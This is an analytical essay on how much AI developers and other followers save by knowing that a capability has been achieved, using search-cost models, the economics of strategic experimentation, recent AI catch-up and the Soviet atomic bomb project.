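# Existence proofs in AI: how much a follower saves by knowing that a capability is achievable

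## What a demonstration tells a follower

In writing about technology, an existence proof is a demonstration that a capability is achievable, whether or not it shows how. (Mathematicians use the phrase more narrowly, for a proof that an object with certain properties exists.) When one AI developer, the leader, shows a system that can do something new, other developers may set out to achieve the same thing. These followers know that the capability is achievable, which the leader did not know when it started. Followers sometimes catch up within months, and this knowledge may be part of the reason. How much it helps matters to any company or government deciding what to keep secret. It also matters to anyone judging a follower's ability from its lag, the time between the leader's achievement and the follower's.

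### Wiener's claim

The classic statement of the idea comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener and concerns the atomic bomb. In the 1954 revision of his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, in the chapter *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, Wiener wrote that the bare fact that atomic explosives existed was "the largest single item of information" the United States could give away about them. He thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer approaches it with a different attitude and is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer".

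Wiener took the reasoning behind this from codebreaking. A codebreaker first needs to know that an intercepted text is a message, because the other side may have mixed in meaningless strings of characters that no amount of skill can decipher. Wiener regarded nature as a code too, with the scientist as the codebreaker. Announcing that the bomb worked told other scientists that one stretch of the code had a meaning. Wiener concluded that the possibility of the bomb was the one secret the United States might have kept. Once it was out, able scientists with decent laboratories anywhere in the world would need only a few years to build a bomb in what he called a "quasi-independent" realization. The "quasi" is fair because independent discovery, strictly speaking, means reaching a result without having learned of the leader's success, and any physicist who read a newspaper after August 1945 knew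 that the bomb worked.

This is a good argument that the news helps, but it does not support the figure of fifty per cent. Wiener did not say whether he meant half the time, half the money or half the difficulty, and he did not compare a group that had the news with a group that lacked it.

The chapter's one example with numbers is an integral equation that Wiener had helped to solve, which turned up in three military projects during the war. Secrecy kept each project from learning what the others had done, so the solution took the equivalent of three independent discoveries. Wiener put the delay at six months to a year, probably considerably more, and the waste at a large number of expensive man-years. The later projects lacked both the method and the knowledge that a solution existed, so his estimates cover the value of both together. Knowing only that someone had solved the equation would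 have saved them some of the delay, but we can't tell from this example how much.

### News, ideas and data

Most of the vocabulary for such distinctions comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when somebody points to ideas or data that are already public. Because there are countless ways of doing harm, an adversary faces what Bostrom calls "a vast search task",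 and a hint about where to look makes the task smaller.

Bostrom classes the "mere demonstration" that something is possible as an idea hazard, and remarks that it can make successful replication more likely. The category doesn't quite fit, because people can hold an idea for years without knowing whether it works, and a demonstration then only makes them more confident in it. At other times the effect is closer to an attention hazard, because the demonstration draws attention to a method that everybody in the field had read about but hardly anybody had pursued.

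In this report, "existence news" means only the information that someone has achieved a capability. Anything else a demonstration reveals, such as the type of method, the scale, the cost or the people involved, is side information. Most side information consists of ideas in Bostrom's sense, and some is data.

Bostrom's typology covers only true information, but a false report of success can also influence a follower, perhaps leading them to spend a year on the wrong method. Bostrom also explicitly leaves open how common or serious the various harms are.

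### What an AI developer searches for

In most of the AI cases, the developers were looking for a way to train a model. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers instead of rules a programmer wrote. A training run sets those numbers. In the first and usually the largest stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and the computer adjusts the numbers a little after every error. The final numbers are the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable machines can use it.

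Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train a model and, by extension, the chips that supply it. A large training run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Nobody can be sure beforehand that a new method will work at full size, so a developer pays for failures as well as for the run that succeeds. The search cost is the money and time spent trying approaches until one works.

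At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led the work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI and other American companies put a huge amount of their compute into research for the next generation, whereas Lin's own side used most of its compute just to deliver what it had promised (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Lin added that the rich sometimes seem to waste their chips on training things that turn out to be useless. Much of this apparent waste is presumably compute used to find out what works, and a follower that learns which experiments succeeded does not have to repeat the whole search.

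A follower can learn from a leader without knowing its methods by using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another model. The follower sends the leader's system a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires access to a working product, but the leader doesn't have to publish anything about how it was built.

### A scale of disclosure

Leaders disclose by degrees. The following order runs roughly from least to most.

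| Form of disclosure | What a follower gains | What the follower still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour | A reason to think that somebody may have succeeded | Any certainty that it is true |
| Announcement | The leader's word, often with a date and a test score | Independent evidence; the method |
| Demonstration | Evidence that the capability is real, at least on the examples shown | A sense of how often it fails; the method |
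| Usable product | Knowledge of its strengths, faults, speed and price; outputs for distillation | The method, apart from what speed and price suggest |
| Paper | The type of method and often the scale | Details that the authors left out; a working implementation |
| Code | The procedure in a form that runs | Often the data; the compute for a training run |
| Trained model | The capability itself, ready to use and modify | Possibly the means of training the next one |

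The steps do not always come in this order. A company can sell a product for years without publishing a paper on it, or release a trained model and say little about the data. Only the first three forms come close to revealing only that the capability is achievable, and even they reveal more. An announcement that lists names identifies who did the work. Its date, combined with what outsiders know about the leader's chips, gives a rough upper limit on the compute used.

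A follower can learn something even from a rumour, the weakest form of demonstration. The historian of science Steven Shapin, reviewing a history of nuclear secrecy, observes that knowing there is a secret gives you some information about what it might be. Bostrom similarly argues that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it.

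A leader that wants to keep its result secret often has to show it to the people who fund the work, and it is hard to do that without showing everyone else. Some scientists on the American bomb project wanted to keep silent. According to University of Chicago Magazine, they argued that if nobody exploded the bomb, even in a test, other countries might assume that the project had failed and never attempt their own. Others replied that the secret would not keep, that holding back might cost many American lives, and that the government had to account for two billion dollars and would need public support before it spent more.

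### Three savings

People who think that existence news is valuable have three kinds of saving in mind.

A demonstration shows a follower that a solution is within reach, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of approaches the follower has to test. For example, a team with ten ideas for improving a model's mathematics has a reason to go on after the sixth failure, when it might otherwise have stopped. How much this helps depends on how doubtful the team was to begin with. To drop any of the ten ideas without testing them, the team needs side information. If it knows how many chips the leader owns, it can drop the four ideas that would need more.

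A demonstration also helps a follower raise money. A research director who asks for a hundred million dollars can point to a rival's working system, whereas the leader's own director had only a hunch and some promising graphs. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the leader's side of this in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*. After the language model GPT-3, the company wanted to build GPT-4 and was heading into models that cost a billion dollars. Altman said those are hard to fund as "a pure science experiment", so OpenAI had to work out how the research could become a business. A follower who starts after the business exists can skip much of that argument. This may allow a project to start two years earlier, or to start at all, even if it doesn't make the project cheaper.

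The last saving is in hiring. A firm that has watched a rival succeed can make offers to the people who built the rival's system, instead of to clever people in general. Tencent made this kind of hire in December 2025, when it appointed Yao Shunyu as chief AI scientist. Yao had joined OpenAI as a researcher in June 2024, and according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026), Yao's expertise in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) suited Tencent's plans for its consumer products. OpenAI had released such an agent in July 2025, which showed that people there knew how to build one. But knowing that a capability is achievable only helps a firm decide whom to recruit. The new employee's knowledge of methods is worth much more, and should be counted separately.

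### Why the news is hard to isolate

All of this is harder to measure because news that a capability is achievable almost never comes without other information. The two best-known recent statements of Wiener's claim both have this problem.

In December 2024, just after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its model V3, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works" and extremely hard to do something new when you don't know whether it will work. Altman had an obvious interest in making rivals' work sound easy, and the news report *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* (2024) took his remark as a dig at DeepSeek and other competitors. V3 had been identifying itself as ChatGPT. This might mean that ChatGPT's answers had entered its training data, by design or by accident, although Google's Gemini has misidentified itself too. A month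 later, Fortune (2025) reported that rumours of distillation had followed V3 since its release. OpenAI said that it had worked with Microsoft to identify attempts to distill its models and had revoked access, but it declined to give details of any evidence about DeepSeek. If the rumours were right, DeepSeek had OpenAI's outputs as well as the knowledge that the capability was achievable, so we cannot infer from its speed how much the knowledge alone helped.

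The other statement came from Yao, speaking at the Beijing summit as Tencent's scientist. In ChinaTalk's translation, Yao said that pretraining is very hard, but because others have proved it doable, Chinese teams are confident of basically figuring it out within a few months or so. When the same people are asked to explore long-term memory, or models that go on learning after training, they don't know how to do it or even whether it can be done. The contrast is striking, and Yao had worked on both sides. But by January 2026 a team that took up pretraining could also draw on years of papers, public code and downloadable trained models, so Yao's few months describe the lag of a follower who has nearly everything on the scale of disclosure. According to the summary in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), Yao said that Chinese teams catch up fast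 once somebody has validated a technical path, which gives a follower much more than the knowledge that the goal is achievable. Yao also named things that news from abroad would not supply, starting with advanced chips.

Wiener's own example doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that something is possible either, because the Soviet physicists who tested a bomb in 1949 had reports from spies as well as the news of Hiroshima.

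A short lag between a leader's demonstration and a follower's success proves little about the value of the news unless we know what else the follower had. It may have read a paper, hired from the leader's staff, stolen documents, distilled a product, or bought chips that had become cheaper since the leader's attempt. It may also have been close enough already to finish at about the same time without the news. The design of the follower's system can help distinguish these explanations. A system that matches the leader's in design as well as performance suggests that information about the method reached the follower. If several followers reach the same capability by visibly different routes, it is more plausible that they had only the news to go on. Design is weak evidence when a problem has only one practical solution, because followers who learned nothing about the method will arrive at the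 leader's design anyway.

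## How knowing that a solution exists changes the cost of a search

Suppose a developer has 20 candidate approaches to some capability, and each costs $5 million to test. At most one of them works. The developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that one does, and considers each approach equally likely to work. Success would be worth $200 million. We can use these invented numbers to separate what the developer saves by learning that a solution exists from what it saves by getting a hint about the method.

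Suppose a developer has 20 approaches to try at $5 million each, and a 20 per cent chance that one of them works and earns $200 million. If one works, it is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so the developer finds it after 10.5 tries on average. If none works, the developer pays for all 20. A full search therefore takes 0.2 × 10.5 + 0.8 × 20 = 18.1 tries on average and costs $90.5 million, for an expected return of $40 million, so it is not worth starting. Testing a few approaches and then quitting would also lose money on average, because the first try costs $5 million for a 1 per cent chance of $200 million, which is worth $2 million, and no later try is worth more than about $2.5 million.

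Now a leader shows that the capability is achievable and reveals nothing else. We assume for the moment that the leader's approach is on the follower's list. The search then takes 10.5 tries and costs $52.5 million on average, and it is certain to earn $200 million, so the follower begins at once.

### What the news saves, and for whom

The cost per success, which is the average spending divided by the chance of success, is $452.5 million without the news ($90.5 million divided by 0.2) and $52.5 million with it.

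The other $400 million went to failed projects. If a developer takes on five such projects without knowing which capabilities are achievable, on average one succeeds at a cost of $52.5 million, and the other four use up $100 million each. A follower that works only on capabilities somebody has already demonstrated doesn't pay for those four.

But a developer might have searched the whole list anyway, out of stubbornness or because it had the money. If the solution exists, this developer needs 10.5 tries on average, with or without the news that it does. The news prevents fruitless searches but doesn't shorten successful ones. Whenever a leader has succeeded, the search was going to be successful, so a follower already committed to it saves no tries on that project.

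Information about the leader's method does shorten the search. Suppose the follower also learns enough to rule out 15 of the 20 approaches. With five left, it needs three tries on average, at a cost of $15 million. The same information would help even a developer that hadn't heard of the leader's success and doubted that any of the approaches worked.

| What the developer knows | Average tries | Average cost | Expected return | Cost per success |
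|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its own list | 18.1 | $90.5M | $40M | $452.5M |
| A hint that leaves five approaches | 4.6 | $23M | $40M | $115M |
| Existence news | 10.5 | $52.5M | $200M | $52.5M |
| Existence news and the hint | 3 | $15M | $200M | $15M |

The value of the news depends heavily on how much the developer doubted that a solution existed. If *p* is the chance it gave to there being one, its cost per success in millions of dollars was 100/*p* − 47.5. A developer that put the chance at 50 per cent faced a cost of $152.5 million, and one that put it at 90 per cent faced about $64 million, so the news saves the second developer very little. If Wiener's "fifty per cent" referred to money, it is right for a developer that had put the chance at about two in three. I doubt that any single percentage holds for developers in general.

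### Going on after failures, and going faster

After ten failures, a developer that doesn't know whether a solution exists should lower its belief that one does from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. A follower that has learned a solution exists remains certain of it, and each failure raises the chance that its next try succeeds, from 1 in 20 at the start to 1 in 10 after ten failures.

Even without the news, the chance that the next try succeeds rises from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent by halfway through the list, because the list shrinks faster than the belief that anything on it works. A developer with good reason to start this search would therefore never have good reason to stop halfway. Real developers do stop, partly because they try their best idea first. Suppose one approach has half of the total chance and the other 19 share the rest. The favourite is worth testing even without the news,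 since $5 million buys a 10 per cent chance of $200 million. If it fails, the belief that anything works drops to 11 per cent, and searching the other 19 would cost $90 million on average for an expected return of $22 million, so the developer gives up. A follower that knows a solution exists keeps going after the same failure and finds it for another $50 million on average.

Continuing to search only helps a developer that could make the right approach work. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI models 341 theorems from advanced mathematical texts, each with its written proof. The models had to translate each proof into a form that the proof-checking program Lean accepts, and could spend up to $200 on each theorem. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 281, but none of the models succeeded on 59, even though a written proof is far more help than knowing that a solution exists.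 Starting again hardly helped the two other models that made three separate attempts at 72 of the theorems. Each solved only one more theorem across all three attempts than in its best single attempt.

The news can also shorten the lag without reducing the number of tries. If each try takes three months, 10.5 tries in sequence take more than two and a half years. A follower that tests five approaches at once needs 2.5 rounds on average, or seven and a half months. It pays for 12.5 tries, because it has to fund every try in the last batch, and spends $62.5 million, 19 per cent more. Few funders would object to the extra cost once they know that the money will produce something. Before the news, they would have had to put $20 million or more every quarter into a search that would probably fail.

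If a follower in one of the historical cases took a quarter of the leader's time, it may have had a leaked method, or it may have had only a bigger budget and the news that a solution existed.

### Counting in bits

Information theory measures both news and hints in bits, and each bit doubles the chance that a given guess is right. Before any news, each approach on the list has a 1 in 100 chance of working. The news that a solution exists raises this to 1 in 20, a gain of 2.3 bits. The hint that leaves five approaches raises it to 1 in 5 for each of them, a gain of another 2 bits. The follower has to get the last 2.3 bits by testing those five.

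So the news and the hint contain about the same amount of information, but they save different things. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, prove that for an idealised search program, each bit removed from the description of a solution halves the time needed to find it. The rule predicts a fourfold saving from the two-bit hint, which is close to the actual factor of 3.5 (from 10.5 tries to 3). The 2.3 bits of news do not reduce a committed searcher's tries, because they only rule out the possibility that no solution exists.

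We can count approaches on a list in an invented example, but for a real hint we need another way to measure the saving. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) provides one for AI models. A prompt (the text given to a model) is worth *b* bits for a certain result if reproducing that result without the prompt typically takes 2 to the power of *b* times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model generates as it works). A three-bit hint therefore reduces the number of tokens needed by seven-eighths. By this measure, a hint is useful if it makes the right answer more likely or reduces the thinking needed to get there.

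Pass tried the measure on twelve school mathematics problems with a small reasoning model, running it 64 times with the first step of a correct solution and 64 times without it. The correct step clearly helped on six problems, while its effect on the rest was harmful, negligible or mixed. A true hint can be worth zero bits to a recipient who already knows it or would do better on another route. Pass didn't test existence news, but the same experiment could test it by telling a model only that somebody has solved the problem and comparing how much searching it does with and without that news.

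Even with an excellent hint, a model still has to carry it out, which can take a lot of computation. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) separated finding a strategy from carrying it out by giving models a sketch of a correct strategy, at most 25 words long, for each of 57 olympiad problems. Each model had three runs per problem, or 171 in total. GPT-5.5 turned the sketch into a valid proof within its first 200,000 tokens in 162 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 113 runs with the same allowance and in 153 with eight times as many tokens.

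The 20-approach example should also include the cost of building the system at full size after the follower finds the right approach. If that costs another $40 million, the hint reduces the total from $92.5 million to $55 million, a saving of 41 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the search alone.

### The incentive to wait

If a follower avoids $400 million of fruitless searching per success, every developer would like somebody else to go first. Economists call this problem strategic experimentation. Their standard model is the two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with one lever that pays a known amount and another whose pay-out is unknown. In *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999), several players face the same machine and learn from one another's results. Information becomes a public good, so each player is tempted to save its own money and watch. But Bolton and Harris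 also found that a player may experiment more today because its results will encourage others to experiment later, and it will learn from their results.

The version closest to existence news is in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005). The risky lever is either good for all players or bad for all of them. A good lever pays out at random times, and a bad one never does. As players try the lever without a payout, they all gradually become less confident that it is good. The first payout to any player makes everyone certain that it is. The others get no share of that payout, and their own payouts come no faster than they would have anyway. They learn only that the lever is worth trying, which is also what a follower learns from existence news.

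Keller and colleagues' formula for when players should give up shows how much earlier they stop when each waits for the others to experiment. Suppose the safe lever brings in one unit a year, a good risky lever brings in four a year on average with one breakthrough every ten years, and players discount the future at 10 per cent a year. A single player should stop when it thinks the chance that the risky lever is good has fallen to 14 per cent. Five players acting for their joint benefit should continue until 5 per cent, since a success would benefit all of them. But if the five act separately and all follow the same strategy, they also stop at 14 per cent. Some projects that would have succeeded are abandoned because no player wants to give up safe income to make the next attempt on behalf of the rest. The encouragement effect that Bolton and Harris found disappears in this version, because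 a player that has a breakthrough already knows everything it wanted to learn from the others.

These players can pull the lever indefinitely, which also explains why they stop halfway while the developer with 20 approaches had no reason to. As failures lower the players' belief that success is possible, their chance of success per dollar falls too, whereas each failure on a finite list at least removes one wrong answer. Research probably lies somewhere in between, since teams think of new variants as they go.

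Neither model includes a prize for being first, and without one it is hard to see why anybody would lead. Firms in a race do compete for such a prize. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that don't know how easy an innovation is. As time passes without success, they become pessimistic, cut their research and may leave the race. A rival's progress can reverse this. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991), a firm that sees a rival succeed at an intermediate stage learns that the project may be easier than it had thought ("If you can do that, why not me?"), but it is also now behind and so less likely to win.

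The leader's success is also both good and bad news for the 20-approach follower. If the leader's head start takes half of the market, succeeding is worth only $100 million to the follower, which still justifies a $52.5 million search. If the leader takes three-quarters, succeeding is worth $50 million, and the follower should search only if it has the hint, which lowers the cost to $15 million.

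Choi suggests that the model may explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation. A leader can also delay showing what it has. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, assumes that rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### How much imitators save in practice

No industrial survey isolates what imitators save by knowing that a product exists, but *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) is a good survey of what they save from all sources together. It uses data from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries on 48 new products, and compares the cost and time of legally imitating each product with those of the original development. Someone had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the survey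 relied on detailed estimates from the innovating firm.

On average the imitator spent 65 per cent of what the innovator had spent and took 70 per cent of the time. Mansfield later described a very wide spread around these averages in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. For about half of the products the cost ratio was either below 40 per cent or above 90 per cent, and for about half the time ratio was either below 40 per cent or above 100 per cent. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because the innovator's work on related products had given it know-how that no patent disclosed and that rivals could not easily get.

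Besides knowing that the product was possible, these imitators could buy it, take it apart and read any patent on it. If all of that together saved 35 per cent of the cost, knowing only that the product was possible presumably saved less. Patents did little to prevent imitation. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that competitors had imitated about 60 per cent of the patented innovations within four years.

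However, I would not treat the 35 per cent as an upper limit on the value of news that a solution exists. The survey compares two firms that both brought a product to market, so the ratio leaves out the innovator's failed projects. Avoiding such projects is the main benefit of the news for a doubtful follower. In the 20-approach example, a follower with only the news would have a ratio of 100 per cent in this survey, because it would make as many tries as a successful leader.

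The costs in the survey also include plant, equipment and the start of manufacturing and marketing, most of which an imitator has to pay for however much it knows. With the $40 million building cost from above, a follower that has both the news and the hint spends 59 per cent of what the leader spent. That is near the survey's average, but the $40 million is made up, so the match means little. The time ratio measures imitation time from when the imitator begins its research, so a firm that waits three years and then copies a product in one has a short imitation time but a lag of four years.

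### Where the example is too simple

The claim that news cannot shorten a fruitful search depends on there being only one solution. If four of the 20 approaches work, a developer finds the first of them after 4.2 tries on average. Suppose a follower thinks it equally likely that one approach works or that four do, and then learns that the leader succeeded within five tries. Such quick success is nearly three times as likely if four approaches work, so the follower should raise its probability of four to 74 per cent. Its expected number of tries then falls from 7.4 to 5.8. This example illustrates Choi's second effect, which benefits even a committed searcher, although the leader's speed is side information.

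Assuming that every approach costs the same is another simplification. Developers often leave the most expensive experiment until last, and may never run it if they don't know that a solution exists. Suppose the twentieth approach costs $60 million and success is worth $200 million. A developer that began with a 20 per cent belief that one of the twenty approaches would work has only about a 1 per cent chance left after 19 failures, and would be foolish to pay for the last. A follower that knows one of them works can infer from the same failures that it must be the twentieth, so paying $60 million is worthwhile. In AI, the most expensive experiment is often an old method at a much larger scale, so knowing that a capability is achievable may change behaviour most when developers are deciding whether to scale up.

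More doubtful is the assumption that the follower has the leader's approach on its list at all. If it does not, the follower spends $100 million on 20 failures while remaining quite sure that the capability is achievable. In this example the search is worth starting only if the chance that the right approach is on the list exceeds about 40 per cent. A strong laboratory in the same field will usually clear that bar. For an outsider, the news that something is possible may be true, interesting and of no practical use. (A hint that crosses out the right approach by mistake does similar damage.)

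Followers also tend to have less money than leaders. A follower that can afford only five tries and knows only that a solution exists will fail three times out of four. The attempt is still worthwhile, because it costs $22.5 million for an expected return of $50 million. With the hint, five tries are always enough. Money for extra tries can substitute for information about the method, so a follower with less money needs the information more.

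A follower may also work less efficiently than the leader. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2019) extends the two-lever model to two players with unequal technology. It shows that there is always an equilibrium in which the weaker player experiments above a certain level of belief and stops below it. News of a breakthrough would raise the weaker player's belief above that level. But the news shows only that the capability is achievable with what the leader had, and a follower with a tenth of the chips can't be sure that it can use the same approach.

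## The Soviet atomic bomb: Hiroshima, espionage and uranium

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. The Soviet Union is the follower Wiener had in mind, but its scientists had much more than the news that a bomb worked. Spies had sent them an American design, and the American government had published an account of its project. Soviet search parties had brought back about 300 tons of uranium compounds from Germany, along with some of the people who knew how to refine them. Russian archives began to open in the 1990s, and historians can now date much of what reached Moscow and what Soviet leaders did about it.

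### A small project, 1939 to 1945

Soviet physicists took up nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, soon after German chemists discovered it in 1938. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out the conditions for a chain reaction, and in 1941 they calculated that the amount of material needed for a bomb was small enough to be practical. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Britain, had reached the same conclusion a year earlier. The historian David Holloway, author of *Stalin and the Bomb*, notes in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that both pairs had started from a paper that Peierls had published in a mathematical journal.

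Accounts differ on how strong this research was. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, say that pre-war Soviet nuclear physics equalled the best in the world. They may be biased, since they work at the institute that grew out of the Soviet bomb laboratory, but Time reported that two RAND Corporation analysts came to a similar view by reading Soviet journals in the Library of Congress. But Peierls, in *The Communist Bomb*, a 1995 review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books, called Soviet nuclear physics "not very strong" and described physicists who could not keep up with discoveries in the West. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped nearly all of the work.

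That summer a committee of physicists advised the British government that a bomb was feasible. A Soviet agent in London obtained the report, and it reached Moscow in the autumn. Until then, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, the assumption had been that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future. The report was not existence news, since no bomb existed, but it showed that capable people had done the calculation and that their government was taking it seriously. Moscow did nothing with it at first. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the information. (A scholarly review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, is kinder to Beria, crediting him with directing the atomic espionage from the start and with alerting Stalin in early 1942.)

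American secrecy was also a clue that a bomb project existed. The physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear physics had stopped appearing in American journals, correctly concluded that there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, saw a similar risk when a Soviet purchasing agent ordered uranium compounds in the United States in 1943. He let the sale go ahead because he thought the Russians would learn something about the state of the American work from a refusal, as Oleynikov (2000) recounts in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*.

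On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order to resume uranium research and find out whether a bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of the project, read the British report that autumn and judged a bomb to be much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. In 1943 he told the official supervising the work that the stolen papers gave important guidelines for research, allowed the project to skip many laborious stages, and revealed new ways of solving the problem. Kurchatov therefore had good reason to think a bomb possible for almost three years before Hiroshima.

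The Soviet government gave Kurchatov very few resources for building a bomb. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, the laboratory he founded in April 1943 began with 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes, 30,000 roubles and ten apartments, and by 1944 it had a staff of 100, including support personnel. The Wilson Center's *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (1943), a progress report to the minister Vyacheslav Molotov, covers an installation for separating uranium that was due by 1 January 1943 but was still only a draft in February. In a note of 1 April 1943, *On the Necessity of Demobilizing V.M. Kelman*, Kurchatov asked for the release of a talented physicist who was serving as a junior lieutenant in Uzbekistan, but the army did not let Kelman go until December 1945.

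In September 1944 Kurchatov spent a month studying 3,000 pages of new intelligence. On the 29th he wrote to Beria that scientific and engineering power was being concentrated abroad on a scale never seen before, and that the situation at home was "completely unsatisfactory". Beria took over the project that December, and it began to move faster. Even so, when he and Kurchatov asked Stalin to expand it in May 1945, after Germany's defeat, they requested about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole project then employed about a thousand people or fewer.

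### What Hiroshima changed

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority. It created a Special Committee under Beria and a directorate to build and run the necessary plants. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." By 1951, according to official Soviet figures, more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it.

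Stalin had known for years that the Americans were working on a bomb. Soviet agents had reported that a test was planned for 10 July 1945, with an expected yield equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on 16 July. At the Potsdam conference later that month, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Truman remembered Stalin replying that he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan, while Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod. Three Soviet participants wrote in their memoirs that Stalin then spoke of speeding up the Soviet project, but the decree came only after Hiroshima.

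So the explosion must have added something to the intelligence, including certainty that a bomb could work. A KGB officer later wrote that Beria had suspected the enemy of trying to draw the Soviet Union into "huge expenditures of resources and effort on work which had no future". The destruction of a city, unlike an intelligence report, could not be forged. The bomb was also more powerful than Soviet leaders had expected. Its use in war made having their own bomb more important to them, because Stalin feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement.

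In the 20-approach example, certainty raises the chance of success, while fear of an American monopoly raises the value of succeeding. Either can make a search worth funding, and both rose in August 1945. The end of the war also freed people and factories, but that can't be the whole explanation. The war in Europe had ended in May, and the request that month was still small, although the Soviet Union was then moving half a million troops east to fight Japan.

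Wiener thought the news of Hiroshima would change how scientists approached the problem. In the Soviet Union, stolen documents had already convinced the leading scientist that a bomb was possible, and the news instead changed how much the government was willing to spend. Wiener believed that the bomb's possibility was "the secret". Soviet intelligence had learned this by 1941, but Soviet leaders did not fully believe it, or did not think it urgent, until 1945.

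### What the spies supplied

For a couple of years, most of Moscow's information about the Manhattan Project came through Britain, the historian John Earl Haynes told the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Britain and the United States had partly merged their programmes, and British scientists went to work in American laboratories. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, joined the Los Alamos laboratory in 1944 and became the most valuable Soviet source. In June 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Historians are still finding other spies. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) describes one called Seborer, whose exact contribution will remain unclear until the American government declassifies its files.

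The intelligence helped the Soviet project avoid some mistakes. Plutonium, which reactors make from uranium, has a property that rules out the simplest kind of bomb. Soviet physicists could not have measured this property because they had no samples, but Fuchs told them about it. Kurchatov also learned from intelligence about a problem that can stop a running reactor.

Above all, the spies provided a design known to work. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb, though probably not an exact one. Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied it because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. The designers also had reason to fear failure. In *Trinity at Dubna*, an account of a reunion of Soviet bomb-makers, Reed and Kramish (1996) write that they disliked relying on a stolen design but faced execution if they failed.

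Khariton's group still tested everything in Fuchs's description for themselves, because they couldn't be sure that he was reliable. Very few of them knew that Fuchs existed. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the espionage, so he proposed promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Some of the scientists believed that a second Soviet group must be working on the same problem. Many learned about the espionage only when the history came out at the end of the Soviet period.

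Much of what the project needed was difficult to steal. Vladimir Barkovsky, who handled Soviet technical intelligence in London during the war, said at the reunion that practical know-how was far harder to transfer than scientific results. Chemists at the plutonium plant in the Urals had a process for purifying the metal, but it worked less than a thousandth as well as predicted, and they had to develop it again from scratch with university laboratory equipment and no protection from radiation. Liya Sokhina, one of the chemists, recalled that only 40 per cent of the metal survived fabrication. She said that American secrets had helped, but that Soviet scientists had to do the hard and dangerous work of producing the plutonium.

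On 24 September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design. Reed and Kramish report that it had half the diameter and two-thirds of the weight of the copied bomb, used less nuclear material and gave twice the yield. The designers could evidently do more than copy, but by then they had already tested a bomb successfully, had a working plutonium plant and had spent years checking the American design. We therefore cannot infer from the 1951 test when they would have succeeded without Fuchs.

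### The Smyth Report

A few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Groves had authorised it as a guide to what the project's scientists could say in public. By the end of 1945, Soviet presses had printed tens of thousands of copies in Russian, and scientists on the Soviet bomb project used it as a textbook.

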